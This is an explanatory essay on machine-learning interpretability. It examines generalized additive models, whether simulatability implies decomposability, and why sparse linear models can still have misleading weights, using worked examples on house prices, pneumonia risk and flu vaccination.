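Generalized additive models make more flexible calculations. Robert Tibshirani, who later introduced lasso, and Trevor Hastie proposed them in 1986. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, give the general form:

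g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D)

Here x₁ to x_D are the features, β₀ is the starting value and each f is a curve that turns one feature into a contribution. The link function g adapts the sum to the kind of outcome. For house prices it can leave the outcome unchanged, and for a probability p it is usually ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, as in logistic regression. If every curve is a straight line, the GAM is an ordinary linear or logistic model.

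Suppose a GAM for house prices has learned this curve for age, in thousands of dollars:

| Age of house in years | 0 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to price | +20 | −10 | −15 | +5 |

A reader can see that the model prices a 30-year-old house $30,000 below a new one, that the decline then slows, and that very old houses gain value again, perhaps because buyers like period features. If two houses differ only in age, subtracting one prediction from the other cancels all the other terms, leaving f(30) − f(0) = −10 − 20 = −30. The difference is the same for a cottage and a mansion, so people can plot each curve and read it alone. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) presents functions that split into such a sum as an important class of decomposable functions.

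Only differences along a curve have a fixed meaning. Zhang and colleagues point out that one can add any constant to one curve and subtract it from another without changing any prediction. Modellers often prevent this by shifting each curve so that its average over the data is zero. The value of −10 at 30 years then means that the house's price is $10,000 lower than it would be if age made its average contribution.

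A curve can also reveal patterns that nobody was looking for. In the pneumonia project, the rule-based system had already exposed the asthma pattern. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a conference talk, a modern GAM revealed that chest pain and heart disease also appeared to lower the risk of death. The neural network from the 1990s had probably learned the same patterns, but nobody had been warned because the rule-based system had no rules about these conditions. In slides on the pneumonia model, Caruana (2022) also advises readers to be wary of jumps at round numbers, which he says are almost always caused by human behaviour or policy. There is no biological reason for risk to jump at a round-numbered age, but doctors may start to treat patients differently at that age.

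### What interactions do to separate reading

Sometimes the effect of one feature depends on another. A garden may add more to the price of a family house than to the price of a studio flat. A GAM can allow for this with terms that take two features, such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂), which a reader can still plot as a coloured grid. But the reader can no longer tell what a garden adds from the garden's own term alone, because having a garden also changes the joint term.

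The number of possible terms also grows quickly. With 461 features, as in the child-welfare model, there are 106,030 possible pairs, so modellers usually select a few. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) notes that people often consider GAMs interpretable if no term involves more than one, two or three features, but that every function is a GAM if a term may involve all the features. Even the largest neural network would then count as a GAM with one unreadable term, so the additive form helps only if each term involves only a few features.

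A subtler difficulty arises with only two features. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show that models with identical predictions can have parts that contradict each other. To adapt their example to house prices, suppose a model adds $20,000 to houses that have both a garden and a garage, and nothing to other houses. Here are three ways to write it, in thousands of dollars:

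| Part | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Garden | 0 | +20 if present | +5 if present, −5 if not |
| Garage | 0 | +20 if present | +5 if present, −5 if not |
| Joint term | +20 if both | −20 if at least one | +5 if both or neither, −5 if only one |

Someone who looked up "garden" would conclude from version A that a garden is worth nothing by itself, from version B that it is worth $20,000, and from version C that it is worth $10,000. Each version is simple enough to run in seconds, and every term has a familiar name.

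Lengerich and colleagues propose a rule for choosing among such versions, which is that the joint term may contain only what single-feature terms cannot express. Their algorithm moves the average of each row and column of the joint term into the single-feature terms, and repeats this until nothing is left to move. If all four combinations of garden and garage are equally common, the result is version C. But the averages depend on how common each combination is, so the rule gives a unique answer only after someone has chosen a population of houses. If 90% of houses had a garage, whether or not they had a garden, the garden would be worth $18,000.

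The problem also occurs in models trained on real data. In one model of California house prices, the joint term for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. This no longer happened after the algorithm moved the separate effects of latitude and longitude out of the joint term. Lengerich and colleagues also trained models to imitate COMPAS, a risk score used in US bail decisions. Many single-feature effects in one common type of model had the opposite sign to those in the others. Applying the algorithm made the models agree much more closely, although the strength of the effects still varied with the population the researchers assumed. An auditor who looked only at the original terms could have been wrong about whether a feature raised or lowered someone's score.

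### Understanding a model and understanding the world

Räz analyzes why people find linear models, trees and GAMs easy to understand. He separates understanding of a model from understanding with a model. Someone understands a model if they grasp how its predictions depend on its inputs. They understand something with a model if they use it to learn about whatever the data describe, such as patients or houses. Räz considers only understanding of models, so he sets aside some of Lipton's doubts about linear models. The sign of the weight on vaccination may change with the choice of other features, but he considers this a problem for people who want to learn about flu, because the weight's role in the finished model is still clear.

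This seems right, and it helps to explain the asthma case. Doctors understood that the weight on asthma lowered the model's predicted risk, but they needed medical knowledge to see that acting on it would be dangerous. Caruana adds that the pneumonia model is already good for a health insurer, and needs repair only before anyone uses it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally receive, whereas a doctor is deciding what care to give.

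But the people who use a model often want both kinds of understanding, and do not separate them. The screeners in Colorado showed almost no interest in how their model worked. Zytek and colleagues report that the screeners wanted information about the case in front of them. Räz would say that a screener puzzled by the missing dates of birth already understood that part of the model. In Lipton's definition, an "intuitive explanation" could mean either kind.

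Räz also looked for a mathematical property that would explain why people can grasp both linear models, which they build up from individual weights, and trees, which they take in from the top down. He found none. Small trees are generally not linear, smooth or even continuous, and the only functions that belong to both families are constants, which predict the same value for everyone. People understand GAMs in two steps: they see from the formula that they can consider each feature separately, then use the plots to see how each feature affects the prediction.

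Räz uses these cases to identify four things that make a model harder to understand: more inputs, larger size, more complicated curves for single features, and more complex interactions. The first two roughly concern simulatability and the last two decomposability. He doubts that anyone can combine them into a single scale. Even a small tree can contain interactions among many features, since each answer determines which question comes next, but people still find it easy to follow because every step is a yes-or-no question.

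### Why there is no agreed test

Researchers can test simulatability by giving people a worksheet and checking their answers against the computer's, as Slack and colleagues did. They have no comparable answers to check against for decomposability. Molnar and colleagues observe that nobody knows what the correct explanation of a model looks like, so explanations can't be scored in a simple way. They list measurable aspects of interpretability, including sparsity, the strength of interactions and a person's ability to run the model, but none of these measures whether a part means anything to a reader.

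Only one of the 106 papers reviewed by Zytek and colleagues measured the interpretability of features in a user study. In that study, 35 people received the definition and formula of each feature and were asked to calculate its value for new data. This tests whether people can do the calculation, which they could do correctly even if the feature meant nothing to them. A survey described in the next section tried to measure decomposability itself.

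Anyone designing a test would also have to settle questions that Lipton's definition leaves open. One is who the readers are, since clinicians and course instructors want different things from a feature. Another is how many meaningless parts a model may have. Lipton requires a meaning for every part, so a single "column 17" among 461 features would disqualify a model, which seems too strict for most purposes. Räz makes a related point about interpretability in general. Defining it by a minimum degree would require a consistent scale and a principled cut-off, and he thinks even the scale is hard to construct. In his later chapter, he calls formal criteria for understanding how a whole model behaves "very hard, if not impossible" to specify.

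The designer would even have to decide what counts as a part. Zhang and colleagues describe neural additive models, which are GAMs that compute each curve with a small neural network. A reader can plot and describe every curve, but almost none of the weights inside the networks has a meaning. Lipton's wording mentions each parameter and calculation, which suggests the stricter reading that the weights count as parts, but people who call GAMs decomposable are usually referring to the curves.

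Asking readers whether they understand the parts is not a reliable test either. The screener who questioned the missing dates of birth revealed a real gap, but a reader of version B of the garden model would probably report no difficulty and wrongly believe that a garden alone adds $20,000 to the predicted price.

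## Whether either notion implies the other

The house-price model is both simulatable and decomposable, and a large neural network is usually neither. Several surveys of explainable AI assume that any model a person can simulate must also have parts that the person understands. Other researchers think that a model can be simulatable without being decomposable, or the reverse.

### The nested view

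Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) hold in their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. They call an algorithmically transparent model decomposable if a person can understand every part of it without additional tools. They call a decomposable model simulatable if it is also self-contained enough for a person to think about as a whole.

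They illustrate this with decision trees. A simulatable tree is fairly small and has few features, all easy to understand. If the tree grows, a person can no longer grasp the whole tree at once but can still read its parts, so it is only decomposable. If it grows further and the relationships between its features become complex, it is only algorithmically transparent.

The ranking depends partly on a change in what "algorithmic transparency" means. Lipton used the term for a property of the training procedure, but Barredo Arrieta and his co-authors also use it for a user's ability to understand how a model gets from input to output. Anyone who can simulate a model understands it in that sense. The ranking fails under Lipton's definition, because a person can work through a small neural network even if its training isn't guaranteed to reach a unique solution.

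Later papers repeat the ranking. *Greybox XAI* (2022) lists the three notions from least to most transparent, ending with simulatability. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, call simulatability the first level, decomposability the second and algorithmic transparency the third. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) gives the levels in the same order but adds that each includes the characteristics of the one before. Taken literally, this means that every decomposable model is simulatable, which reverses the original claim. The reversal is probably a slip, since Barredo Arrieta and his co-authors list the levels in one order and define them in the opposite order.

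These surveys build the ranking into their definitions and don't argue for it separately. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also don't apply it consistently. They write that a linear model with heavily engineered features is no longer decomposable, and that an excessively large one may not be simulatable. They treat k-nearest neighbours, a method that predicts from the most similar past cases, the same way, saying that using too many neighbours impedes simulation and that complex features hinder decomposability. If every simulatable model were decomposable, a model that lost decomposability because nobody understood its features would also lose simulatability.

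Apart from the apparent slip, both sides agree that a decomposable model need not be simulatable. For example, *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022) imitates a neural network with a decision tree that has a small linear model at the end of each path. If the features are understandable, the paper counts such a tree as decomposable at any size, but as simulatable only if it is not too deep. So the two sides disagree about whether a model can be simulatable when its parts mean nothing to the person running it.

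### The view that the two are separate

Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, define simulatability as manual replication of a model's operation, and require comprehensible elements only for the other two notions. They also describe a sparse linear model trained on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent inputs such as text or images. They call this model transparent but not interpretable, and think that reasoning about it would not help much. They don't say whether it is simulatable, but it meets their definition if it has few enough terms for a person to compute the sum by hand.

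In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) discuss sparsity, simulatability, modularity and the meaning of the features under separate headings. A model is modular if a person can interpret a meaningful portion of its prediction process independently. This is weaker than decomposability, which requires every part to have a meaning. Their example of a simulatable model is a list of seven if-then statements that predicts the risk of a stroke within a year, learned from the records of 12,586 patients with an irregular heartbeat. Their example of a modular model is the pneumonia GAM, which has 46 features and additional terms for pairs of features. They consider modular models harder to understand than simulatable ones, but they don't claim that every simulatable model is modular. Delcaillau, Ly and colleagues (2022) keep the same headings in *Model Transparency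 and Interpretability*, a survey for the insurance industry.

The theory in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) makes the separation formal. It starts from a user who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time or computing power. One of its premises is that the model and the user must agree on what each concept means. Another is that the model may combine concepts only in ways the user can feasibly reason about. Barbiero and colleagues point out that a rule with a thousand conditions could be well defined throughout, yet no human could meaningfully process it. Such a rule can satisfy the premise about meaning but violate the one about complexity. A rule with a single condition would satisfy the premise about complexity but violate the one about meaning if the model and the user understood that condition differently.

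### Two phrases in Lipton's definition

Both sides cite Lipton, and his text partly supports each. He first describes simulatability as a person's ability to "contemplate the entire model at once", and then as the ability to "step through every calculation" in reasonable time.

Later authors often combine the two descriptions or switch between them. Billa and colleagues require that a person can inspect the entire model at once and calculate its output. Molnar and colleagues equate simulatability with understanding a model in its entirety in one passage, and with being able to run it on a given input in another. Delcaillau and colleagues call simulatability an almost full transparency of the model, but their test is only whether a person can calculate the prediction.

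A person can step through a model's calculations without understanding what its parts mean. To multiply the value in column 17 by 15, they need the value and the weight but don't need to know that the column counts bathrooms. If simulatability means only being able to step through the calculations, it doesn't imply decomposability.

Contemplating the entire model could include understanding what its parts mean. It would be odd to say that someone had the whole house-price model in mind if they didn't know it was about houses. On this reading the nested view is correct, but only because the definition of simulatability already requires knowing what the parts mean. The definition can also be read without that requirement, since a person can hold the formula y = 2a − b in mind without knowing what a and b stand for.

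Building meaning into the definition of simulatability would also make the house-price model unsimulatable if a column were renamed, although the calculation would be the same. People would then need a new word for the property that the model had kept. Very few models would qualify in any case. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) equates simulatability with understanding a model as a whole. It suggests that a person of normal cognition could understand at most a linear regression with two variables, or a decision tree with two levels of questions and four end points. By those limits, the house-price model, which has three features, would be too large, and so would the seizure score 2HELPS2B, although doctors can add it up without a computer.

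Lipton's own conclusions favour reading simulatability as the ability to step through a model's computation, without necessarily understanding what its parts mean. When he criticises linear models, he attributes their loss of simulatability to size, and links engineered features only to the loss of decomposability. If simulatability required understanding the parts, a small model with heavily engineered features would lose both. *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* also follows this reading of Lipton. It requires that a biologist be able to carry out the computations for a single example step by step, and lists the meaning of the parts as a further requirement.

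There is also a philosophical reason to keep the two descriptions of simulatability apart. According to *Transparency as Answerability* (2026), Kathleen Creel distinguishes three forms of transparency in computing, any of which can occur without the others. People may know how an algorithm works as a whole, how the code implements it, or what happened in a particular run of the program. Contemplating a model resembles the first form, and working through one prediction resembles the third.

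### One model for each combination

If simulatability means being able to step through the calculation, all four combinations of the two properties are possible:

| | Every part has a meaning | Important parts have no meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **A person can run it by hand** | A clinical score with three items | A linear model with three terms, each a principal component |
| **Nobody can run it by hand in reasonable time** | A GAM with 200 named features | A dense neural network that takes embeddings as input |

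A clinical score might give one point each for being over 65, having low blood pressure and being confused. A nurse could add it up in seconds and would know what each point stands for.

The model below it in the left-hand column is a GAM with one curve for each of 200 named features. An expert can read any curve alone, and for this reason Billa and colleagues count even computationally complex additive models as decomposable. But running the model by hand means reading a value off each of the 200 plots and adding them up. At ten seconds per reading and five per addition, this would take 50 minutes. A very patient person might call that reasonable, but nobody could contemplate all 200 curves at once.

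One could also dispute the placement from the other side. Molnar and colleagues think that linear models are no longer very interpretable when they have hundreds of features and complex interaction terms. This GAM has no interaction terms, so an expert can still read each curve separately, but would need a long time to read them all.

The model on principal components is the case that the nested view rules out. Principal component analysis replaces the original features with new ones, each a weighted sum of all the originals, which capture as much of the variation in the data as possible. Applied to the sales records with 200 features per house, it might lead to this model, with prices in thousands of dollars:

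price = 350 + (40 × component 1) − (12 × component 2) + (7 × component 3)

A person can make a prediction from the three component values in only six steps. But if each component combines floor area, distance to a school, roof type and 197 other features, nobody can say what the weight of 40 means in terms of houses.

Not every such model belongs in this cell. Murdoch and colleagues note that principal component analysis can often find a few dimensions that people can interpret. If a component gave large weights to floor area, number of rooms and plot size, and very small weights to everything else, an estate agent would recognise it as the size of the property. Murdoch and colleagues also describe a related method that broke images of gene activity in fruit-fly embryos into 21 patterns, which biologists could interpret as regions that later become organs.

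The placement also assumes that the person is given the component values. Computing all three from the original features would take 600 multiplications and 597 additions. The calculation can be shortened because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. If the number of bathrooms has a weight of 0.10 in the first component, 0.05 in the second and −0.20 in the third, an extra bathroom changes the price by 40 × 0.10 − 12 × 0.05 + 7 × (−0.20) = 2, or $2,000. Doing the same for every feature gives an ordinary linear model with 200 named features, which takes 400 steps to run.

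The two versions make identical predictions, but only the short one is simulatable and only the long one is decomposable. Both properties therefore depend on how a model is written, not on what it predicts. Someone who needs both properties might have to keep both versions.

The last model in the table usually has no such translation. Suppose a network takes an embedding with 768 coordinates and has one middle layer of 100 units and a single output. It needs 76,900 multiplications, which would take more than 21 hours at one per second. Its inputs have no familiar meaning, and each middle unit mixes all of them.

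### People who ran models with meaningless inputs

The user study by Slack and colleagues shows that the disputed combination, simulatability without decomposability, occurs in practice. The models' inputs were labelled a to e, and these letters had no meaning even to the researchers, who had trained the models on artificial data. Participants still did better than chance at running all three types of model. None of these models was decomposable by Lipton's standard, since he disqualifies models with anonymous inputs.

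Participants also did well with trees when an input changed and they had to give the new answer without a worksheet, so at least some of them could reason about how the model would respond. A defender of the nested view therefore can't reply that every participant just followed instructions without thinking about the model as a whole, although this may be true of many who filled in the worksheets.

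A defender could also say that the participants did understand the parts, because they knew what it means to compare a with −80 or multiply b by 0.05. In that sense, anyone who can follow a calculation understands its parts, so simulatability does imply decomposability. But the implication is then trivial, and even the model on principal components would count as decomposable. Barredo Arrieta and his co-authors don't seem to have this sense in mind, since they require every input to be readily interpretable.

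Every participant in the study worked with meaningless inputs. Without a comparison group given meaningful ones, the study can't show whether meaning affects how well people run a model.

### A survey that asked about both notions

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, asked people about both notions in the same survey. A program generated 1,000 formulas with up to four variables, using arithmetic, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. Each respondent answered four multiple-choice questions meant to test simulatability and four meant to test decomposability, and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers recruited through university departments, Twitter and a Reddit forum on mathematics, and received 334 responses.

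One simulatability question gave the formula (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) and asked which of four numbers was closest to its output when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. The top of the fraction is 41 and the bottom is about −1, so the answer is −41. One decomposability question asked how 5 × √sin(x − 3.14) behaves as x goes from −1 to 1. The sine is negative when x is positive, and negative numbers have no real square root, so the right answer is that the function is bounded but not always defined.

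The second question is about how a formula behaves when one variable changes. It couldn't have been about what the variable means, because x refers to nothing. Answering it is closer to de Regt and Dieks's idea of recognising a theory's qualitative consequences without exact calculation than to Lipton's decomposability. Some of the simulatability questions were also about behaviour, since respondents had to pick the graph that matched a formula. The two sets of questions therefore overlapped, and neither tested whether the parts had a meaning.

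Virgolin and colleagues then pooled the answers, on the assumption that both kinds of question were equally good measures of interpretability. They grouped formulas of similar make-up, multiplied the share of correct answers in each group by the average confidence, and fitted a linear model to the resulting 73 data points:

interpretability = 79.1 − 0.2 × (size) − 0.5 × (operations) − 3.4 × (non-arithmetic operations) − 4.5 × (non-arithmetic operations applied directly to one another)

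Size counts every variable, constant and operation. The model accounted for about half of the variation in groups of formulas that it had not seen in training. This was enough for its purpose of helping a search program find accurate formulas that people could read. The model also shows that counting symbols misses a lot, because a sine inside a square root lowers the score far more than an extra addition does.

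The survey can't settle whether one notion implies the other. Pooling the answers hides whether the formulas that people could calculate were also the ones whose behaviour they could describe. The data are public, so someone could separate the answers, but the result still wouldn't show whether the formulas' features meant anything to people. For example, the house-price formula has 13 symbols, six of which are arithmetic operations, so it scores 79.1 − 2.6 − 3.0 = 73.5. It would get the same score if all its features were anonymous columns.

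### What a better test would vary

A better experiment would independently vary the number of features in a model and whether their names are meaningful. Participants could receive a house-price model with either three or 30 features, labelled with either real names or placeholders such as "column 17". The weights and the values for each house would be the same under both kinds of label. Participants would calculate a price and find a weight that the researchers had made implausible, such as a large negative one for bathrooms. The researchers would score the two tasks separately.

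If the two notions are separate, the model's size should matter most for calculating the price, and feature names should matter most for finding the bad weight. Names might also help with the calculation, since someone who knows that the result is a house price would notice that $35 million must be a mistake. This would link the two notions in practice, even though neither logically implies the other.

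Feature names also let people guess a model's output from prior knowledge. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) hid the names in its user study to prevent this. An experiment that compares named with unnamed features can't hide them all, so it would need enough houses for which the model predicts a surprising price.

Existing experiments cover parts of this design. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 people that varied the number of features and whether participants could see inside the model, but not what the features meant. The closest attempt to vary meaning is a 2017 experiment described in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018). Participants worked with logical rules whose properties and relations had either meaningful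 or meaningless names, and meaningful names did not consistently make them faster. We would expect this result if people can follow rules without knowing what they are about. But answer times don't measure whether participants given meaningful names would have been better at noticing a rule that made no sense.

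## Why a sparse model need not have meaningful parts

People often make a model sparse because they want it to be interpretable. This works for simulatability, since every weight that becomes zero saves a multiplication and an addition. It doesn't secure decomposability, for a reason that takes four steps to state:

1. Sparsity limits how many parts a model has. In a linear model, it limits the number of non-zero weights.
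2. A model is decomposable only if each of its parts means something to the person reading it.
3. The meaning of a part depends on what its input refers to and on what its weight reflects in the training data. A limit on the number of parts settles neither.
4. A model can therefore be sparse without being decomposable.

The first two steps only restate definitions, so anyone who disagrees has to reject the third. They might say that sparse training tends to pick out meaningful parts, which is plausible but can fail even for small linear models. Their reasoning would be that if a model may use only three facts about a house, training should keep the three that matter most, and buyers and sellers presumably have words for those.

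### A hundred weights or one

Whether a linear model is sparse depends on the coordinates that the modeller uses to describe the inputs. Take the model 3x₁ + 4x₂, which has two non-zero weights. Now describe each case by two new numbers:

z = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂

v = −0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂

This rotation turns the two axes without stretching them, and anyone who knows z and v can recover x₁ and x₂. In the new coordinates the model is 5z, with a weight of zero on v. When x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the original model gives 6 + 4 = 10. The new version gives the same result, because z = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 and 5 × 2 = 10.

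The same thing works for every linear model. Write the model as w·x, short for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and let ‖w‖ be the length of the list of weights, √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²). Unless all the weights are zero, one can define a first new coordinate

z = w·x / ‖w‖

and choose the other n − 1 coordinates at right angles to it and to each other, which is always possible. Multiplying both sides by ‖w‖ gives w·x = ‖w‖z. The model now has a single term, and its weight on every other coordinate is zero. If the model has a starting value, that stays as it was.

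With 100 weights of 0.5, ‖w‖ = √(100 × 0.25) = 5, and z is a tenth of the sum of the features, so the model reduces to 5z. If the features add up to 30, the original model gives 0.5 × 30 = 15 and the reduced one gives 5 × 3 = 15. Reversing the rotation would turn a model with one weight into one with a hundred. The predictions are the same in either form, so sparsity can't be a property of what a model predicts. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) make the same point about linearity in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, arguing that a model is linear only relative to a fixed set of input features.

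The rotation also doesn't determine whether z means anything. Suppose the 100 features are a student's marks on 100 exam questions. Then z is a tenth of the total mark, which a teacher would probably find more meaningful than the mark on question 37. If the features are instead 100 assorted facts about a house, each standardised, z is a tenth of the sum of floor area, distance to a school, age of the boiler and so on, which no one has a word for. The two models are equally sparse and have the same weight.

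Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023), in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, think this problem affects most linear models, including those with familiar features. They consider weights informative when all the features measure the same property, such as temperature at different times. But they see no physical meaning in a sum such as 5 × blood pressure + 3 × body temperature + 7 × body mass index, however easy it is to compute. Their objection seems too strict for the house-price model, where each weight converts its feature into dollars and the sum is a price. It is more convincing for a diagnostic score whose total has no unit and is only compared with a threshold.

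They also point out that weights depend on units. If a model multiplies the area of a tumour in square millimetres by 0.3 and its percentage growth by 0.5, growth may look more important. If the area is measured in square centimetres instead, its weight becomes 30, and the order reverses.

Lasso has the same problem, because its penalty depends on the coordinates. In the example with 100 weights, the absolute weights add up to 50 before the rotation and 5 after it, so lasso penalises the same predictions ten times as heavily before the rotation. (Ridge regression penalises both versions equally, since the squared weights add up to 25 in each.) Lasso therefore favours models that are sparse in the features the modeller supplied. If the resulting model has meaningful parts, that is largely because those features were meaningful.

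### Should the cost of computing z count?

Collapsing a hundred terms into one looks like cheating because someone who starts with the original features must compute z first, as with the principal components in the previous section. Computing z takes 199 steps, and multiplying it by 5 brings the total to 200, one more than the original model needs.

The work of computing a model's inputs must count against simulatability at least sometimes, since otherwise every model would be simulatable. For example, one could use the output of the largest neural network as an input, z, to the model "prediction = 1 × z".

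But the work of preparing a model's inputs can't always count as part of the model either. Floor area is a sum of room areas, each a length times a width, and nobody adds those steps to a house-price model. Body mass index is weight divided by the square of height, yet doctors treat it as a single fact about a patient. The seizure score 2HELPS2B starts from findings that a neurologist has already read off a brain-wave recording. In each case someone did work before the model's first step, and there is no natural point to start counting steps.

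Lipton's definition of simulatability has a person start from "the input data" without specifying which data these are. It would be sensible to start from the values the person has or can check. An estate agent who trusts the z a supplier provides then needs one step, while a homeowner who wants to verify the valuation from facts about the house needs 200. Simulatability therefore depends on the starting point, much as decomposability depends on the reader.

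Choosing a starting point doesn't give z a meaning, though. The homeowner who computes z from 100 familiar features knows exactly what went into it but may still have no idea what it represents.

### Weights that stand in for missing features

Using only familiar features in their original form avoids these problems and gives the inputs meanings, but the weights can still be misleading. When two features are correlated and one drops out of the model, the weight on the remaining feature includes part of the dropped feature's effect.

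Let y = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ might be floor area and x₂ the number of rooms. Both are standardised, meaning that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The full model gives each feature a weight of 1. If the modeller allows only x₁, the weight with the smallest squared error is the average of x₁ × y:

average of x₁(x₁ + x₂) = average of x₁² + average of x₁x₂ = 1 + 0.8 = 1.8

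The weight on floor area rises from 1 to 1.8, although nothing about houses has changed. The extra 0.8 comes from the rooms that larger houses tend to have. The variance of y is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6, and the model with one feature leaves only 0.36 of it unexplained. A modeller would probably be pleased with this simplification, since it keeps 90% of the explanatory power with half the features.

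By symmetry, a model with only x₂ would give it a weight of 1.8 and fit just as well, so which feature looks important depends on which one the modeller kept. (Lasso wouldn't break this tie, because it would shrink both weights equally, but a strict limit on the number of features forces the modeller to drop one.) The sign can also change. If y = x₁ − 2x₂, the weight on x₁ in a model without x₂ is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, although x₁ has a positive weight in the full model.

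A weight describes how a model's prediction changes when one feature changes and the model's other features stay the same, and a sparse model has fewer other features to hold fixed. In a house-price model with 200 features, the weight on bathrooms describes a change with the 199 others held fixed. In a model with three features, only two others are held fixed and everything else can vary with bathrooms, so the explanation of the weight is shorter but easier to misunderstand.

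Lipton's example of flu and vaccination, in which the sign of the association depends on the other features, shows how serious this can be. He gives no figures, but it is easy to invent some for 6,000 people:

| Group | People | Share vaccinated | Flu risk if vaccinated | Flu risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old people, infants and people with immunodeficiency (1,000 each) | 3,000 | 90% | 16% | 20% |
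| Everyone else | 3,000 | 10% | 2% | 6% |

Vaccination lowers the risk by four percentage points in both groups, so a linear model with all four features (vaccination and the three conditions) gives vaccination a weight of −4. But a model with vaccination as its only feature gives it a weight of +7.2, because 438 of the 3,000 vaccinated people get the flu (14.6%), compared with 222 of the 3,000 unvaccinated people (7.4%).

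A limit of one feature would also select vaccination. Vaccination picks out 90% of the vulnerable people and each of the three conditions only a third, so vaccination gives a lower squared error than any single condition. The demand for sparsity made a protective vaccine look like a risk factor, even though all four features were in the data. Huber and colleagues warn that a penalty can suppress a cause and keep a feature that merely depends on it.

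### Features that only correct other features

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show that a feature can survive a strict limit on the number of features and still have nothing to do with the outcome. In a simple case, one sensor on a person's head records a brain signal that reveals what the person is doing, plus interference from the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the brain signal perfectly, so the best linear model has weights of 1 and −1. Someone who took large weights as a sign of brain activity would wrongly conclude that the signal is present at both sensors.

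In another of their examples, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition that the model should detect, while the second is almost useless on its own, with a correlation of 0.04. The best linear combination reaches 0.92, and it gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* describes a general version, in which the strength of the interference can differ between features. If the interference is ten times weaker in the second feature than in the first, the second feature needs a weight ten times as large to cancel it.

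Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. It has no association with the outcome, but it improves predictions by removing noise from a feature that does. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example in their later critique of explainable AI. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. To make this concrete, suppose that normal blood pressure is 90 plus half a person's age, and that the risk depends only on the excess over normal:

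risk score = blood pressure − 0.5 × age − 90

This model has two familiar features and is easy to run. A reader might conclude from its negative weight on age that older people are safer, but in this population the disease is equally common at every age. The weight is negative because the normal reading rises with age, so a reading of 130 is 20 above normal for a 40-year-old but only 5 above normal for a 70-year-old.

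Sparse training would remove age from this model only if the penalty were strong enough to sacrifice accuracy, because age improves the model's predictions. Haufe and colleagues stress that a feature with a non-zero weight in a sparse model may still be a suppressor. They conclude more broadly that nobody can interpret a trained model unambiguously, however simple it is, without knowing how the features in its training data relate to each other and to the outcome. If age and blood pressure were unrelated, the same two weights would mean that age itself lowers the risk. Haufe and colleagues raise the same difficulty for a hiring model with a non-zero weight on sex or race. Nobody can tell from the weight alone whether the model is using that attribute to predict how well people will work or to remove the attribute's influence from another feature.

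Haufe and colleagues offer a partial remedy for linear models in the neuroimaging paper. They convert the weights into an "activation pattern", which, for a model with one output, measures how strongly each feature varies with the model's prediction. In the heartbeat example, the second sensor gets a value of zero because it varies independently of the recovered brain signal. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging study, uses this conversion because the raw weights are tuned for prediction and don't show how each connection in the brain relates to behaviour.

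The converted numbers and the weights measure different things. For y = x₁ + x₂ with a correlation of 0.8 between the features, the conversion gives both features a value of 1.8, the same number each got when it was alone in the model. That is a fair summary of how floor area and price go together, but the weight of 1 gives the effect of floor area on the model's output when the number of rooms stays the same.

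### When the true relationship is curved

Irrelevant features can also enter a sparse model because its form is too simple for the data. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Explainable AI for Trees*, using health records of 14,407 Americans with 79 features per person. They kept the real features but replaced the outcome with an artificial one that depended only on age and body mass index. The effect of age was always linear, while the effect of body mass index ranged, over 11 versions of the data, from linear to fully U-shaped, with higher risk for both thin and heavy people.

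They then trained a logistic regression with the lasso penalty on each version, choosing the strength of the penalty by accuracy on separate data. To measure how much the model relied on the other 77 features, they added up how far those features moved its predictions, ignoring the direction. The total grew as the curve became more pronounced, and even a moderate curve led the model to use irrelevant features. A straight line can't follow a U-shape, but other health measurements have a curved relationship with body mass index, and the model used them to approximate the U-shape. This made it slightly more accurate than a linear model restricted to the two correct features.

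Boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, used only age and body mass index in all 11 versions. But the linear model was more accurate when the curve was slight, so a modeller who compared only accuracy could have chosen it and then read meaning into features that played no part in producing the outcome.

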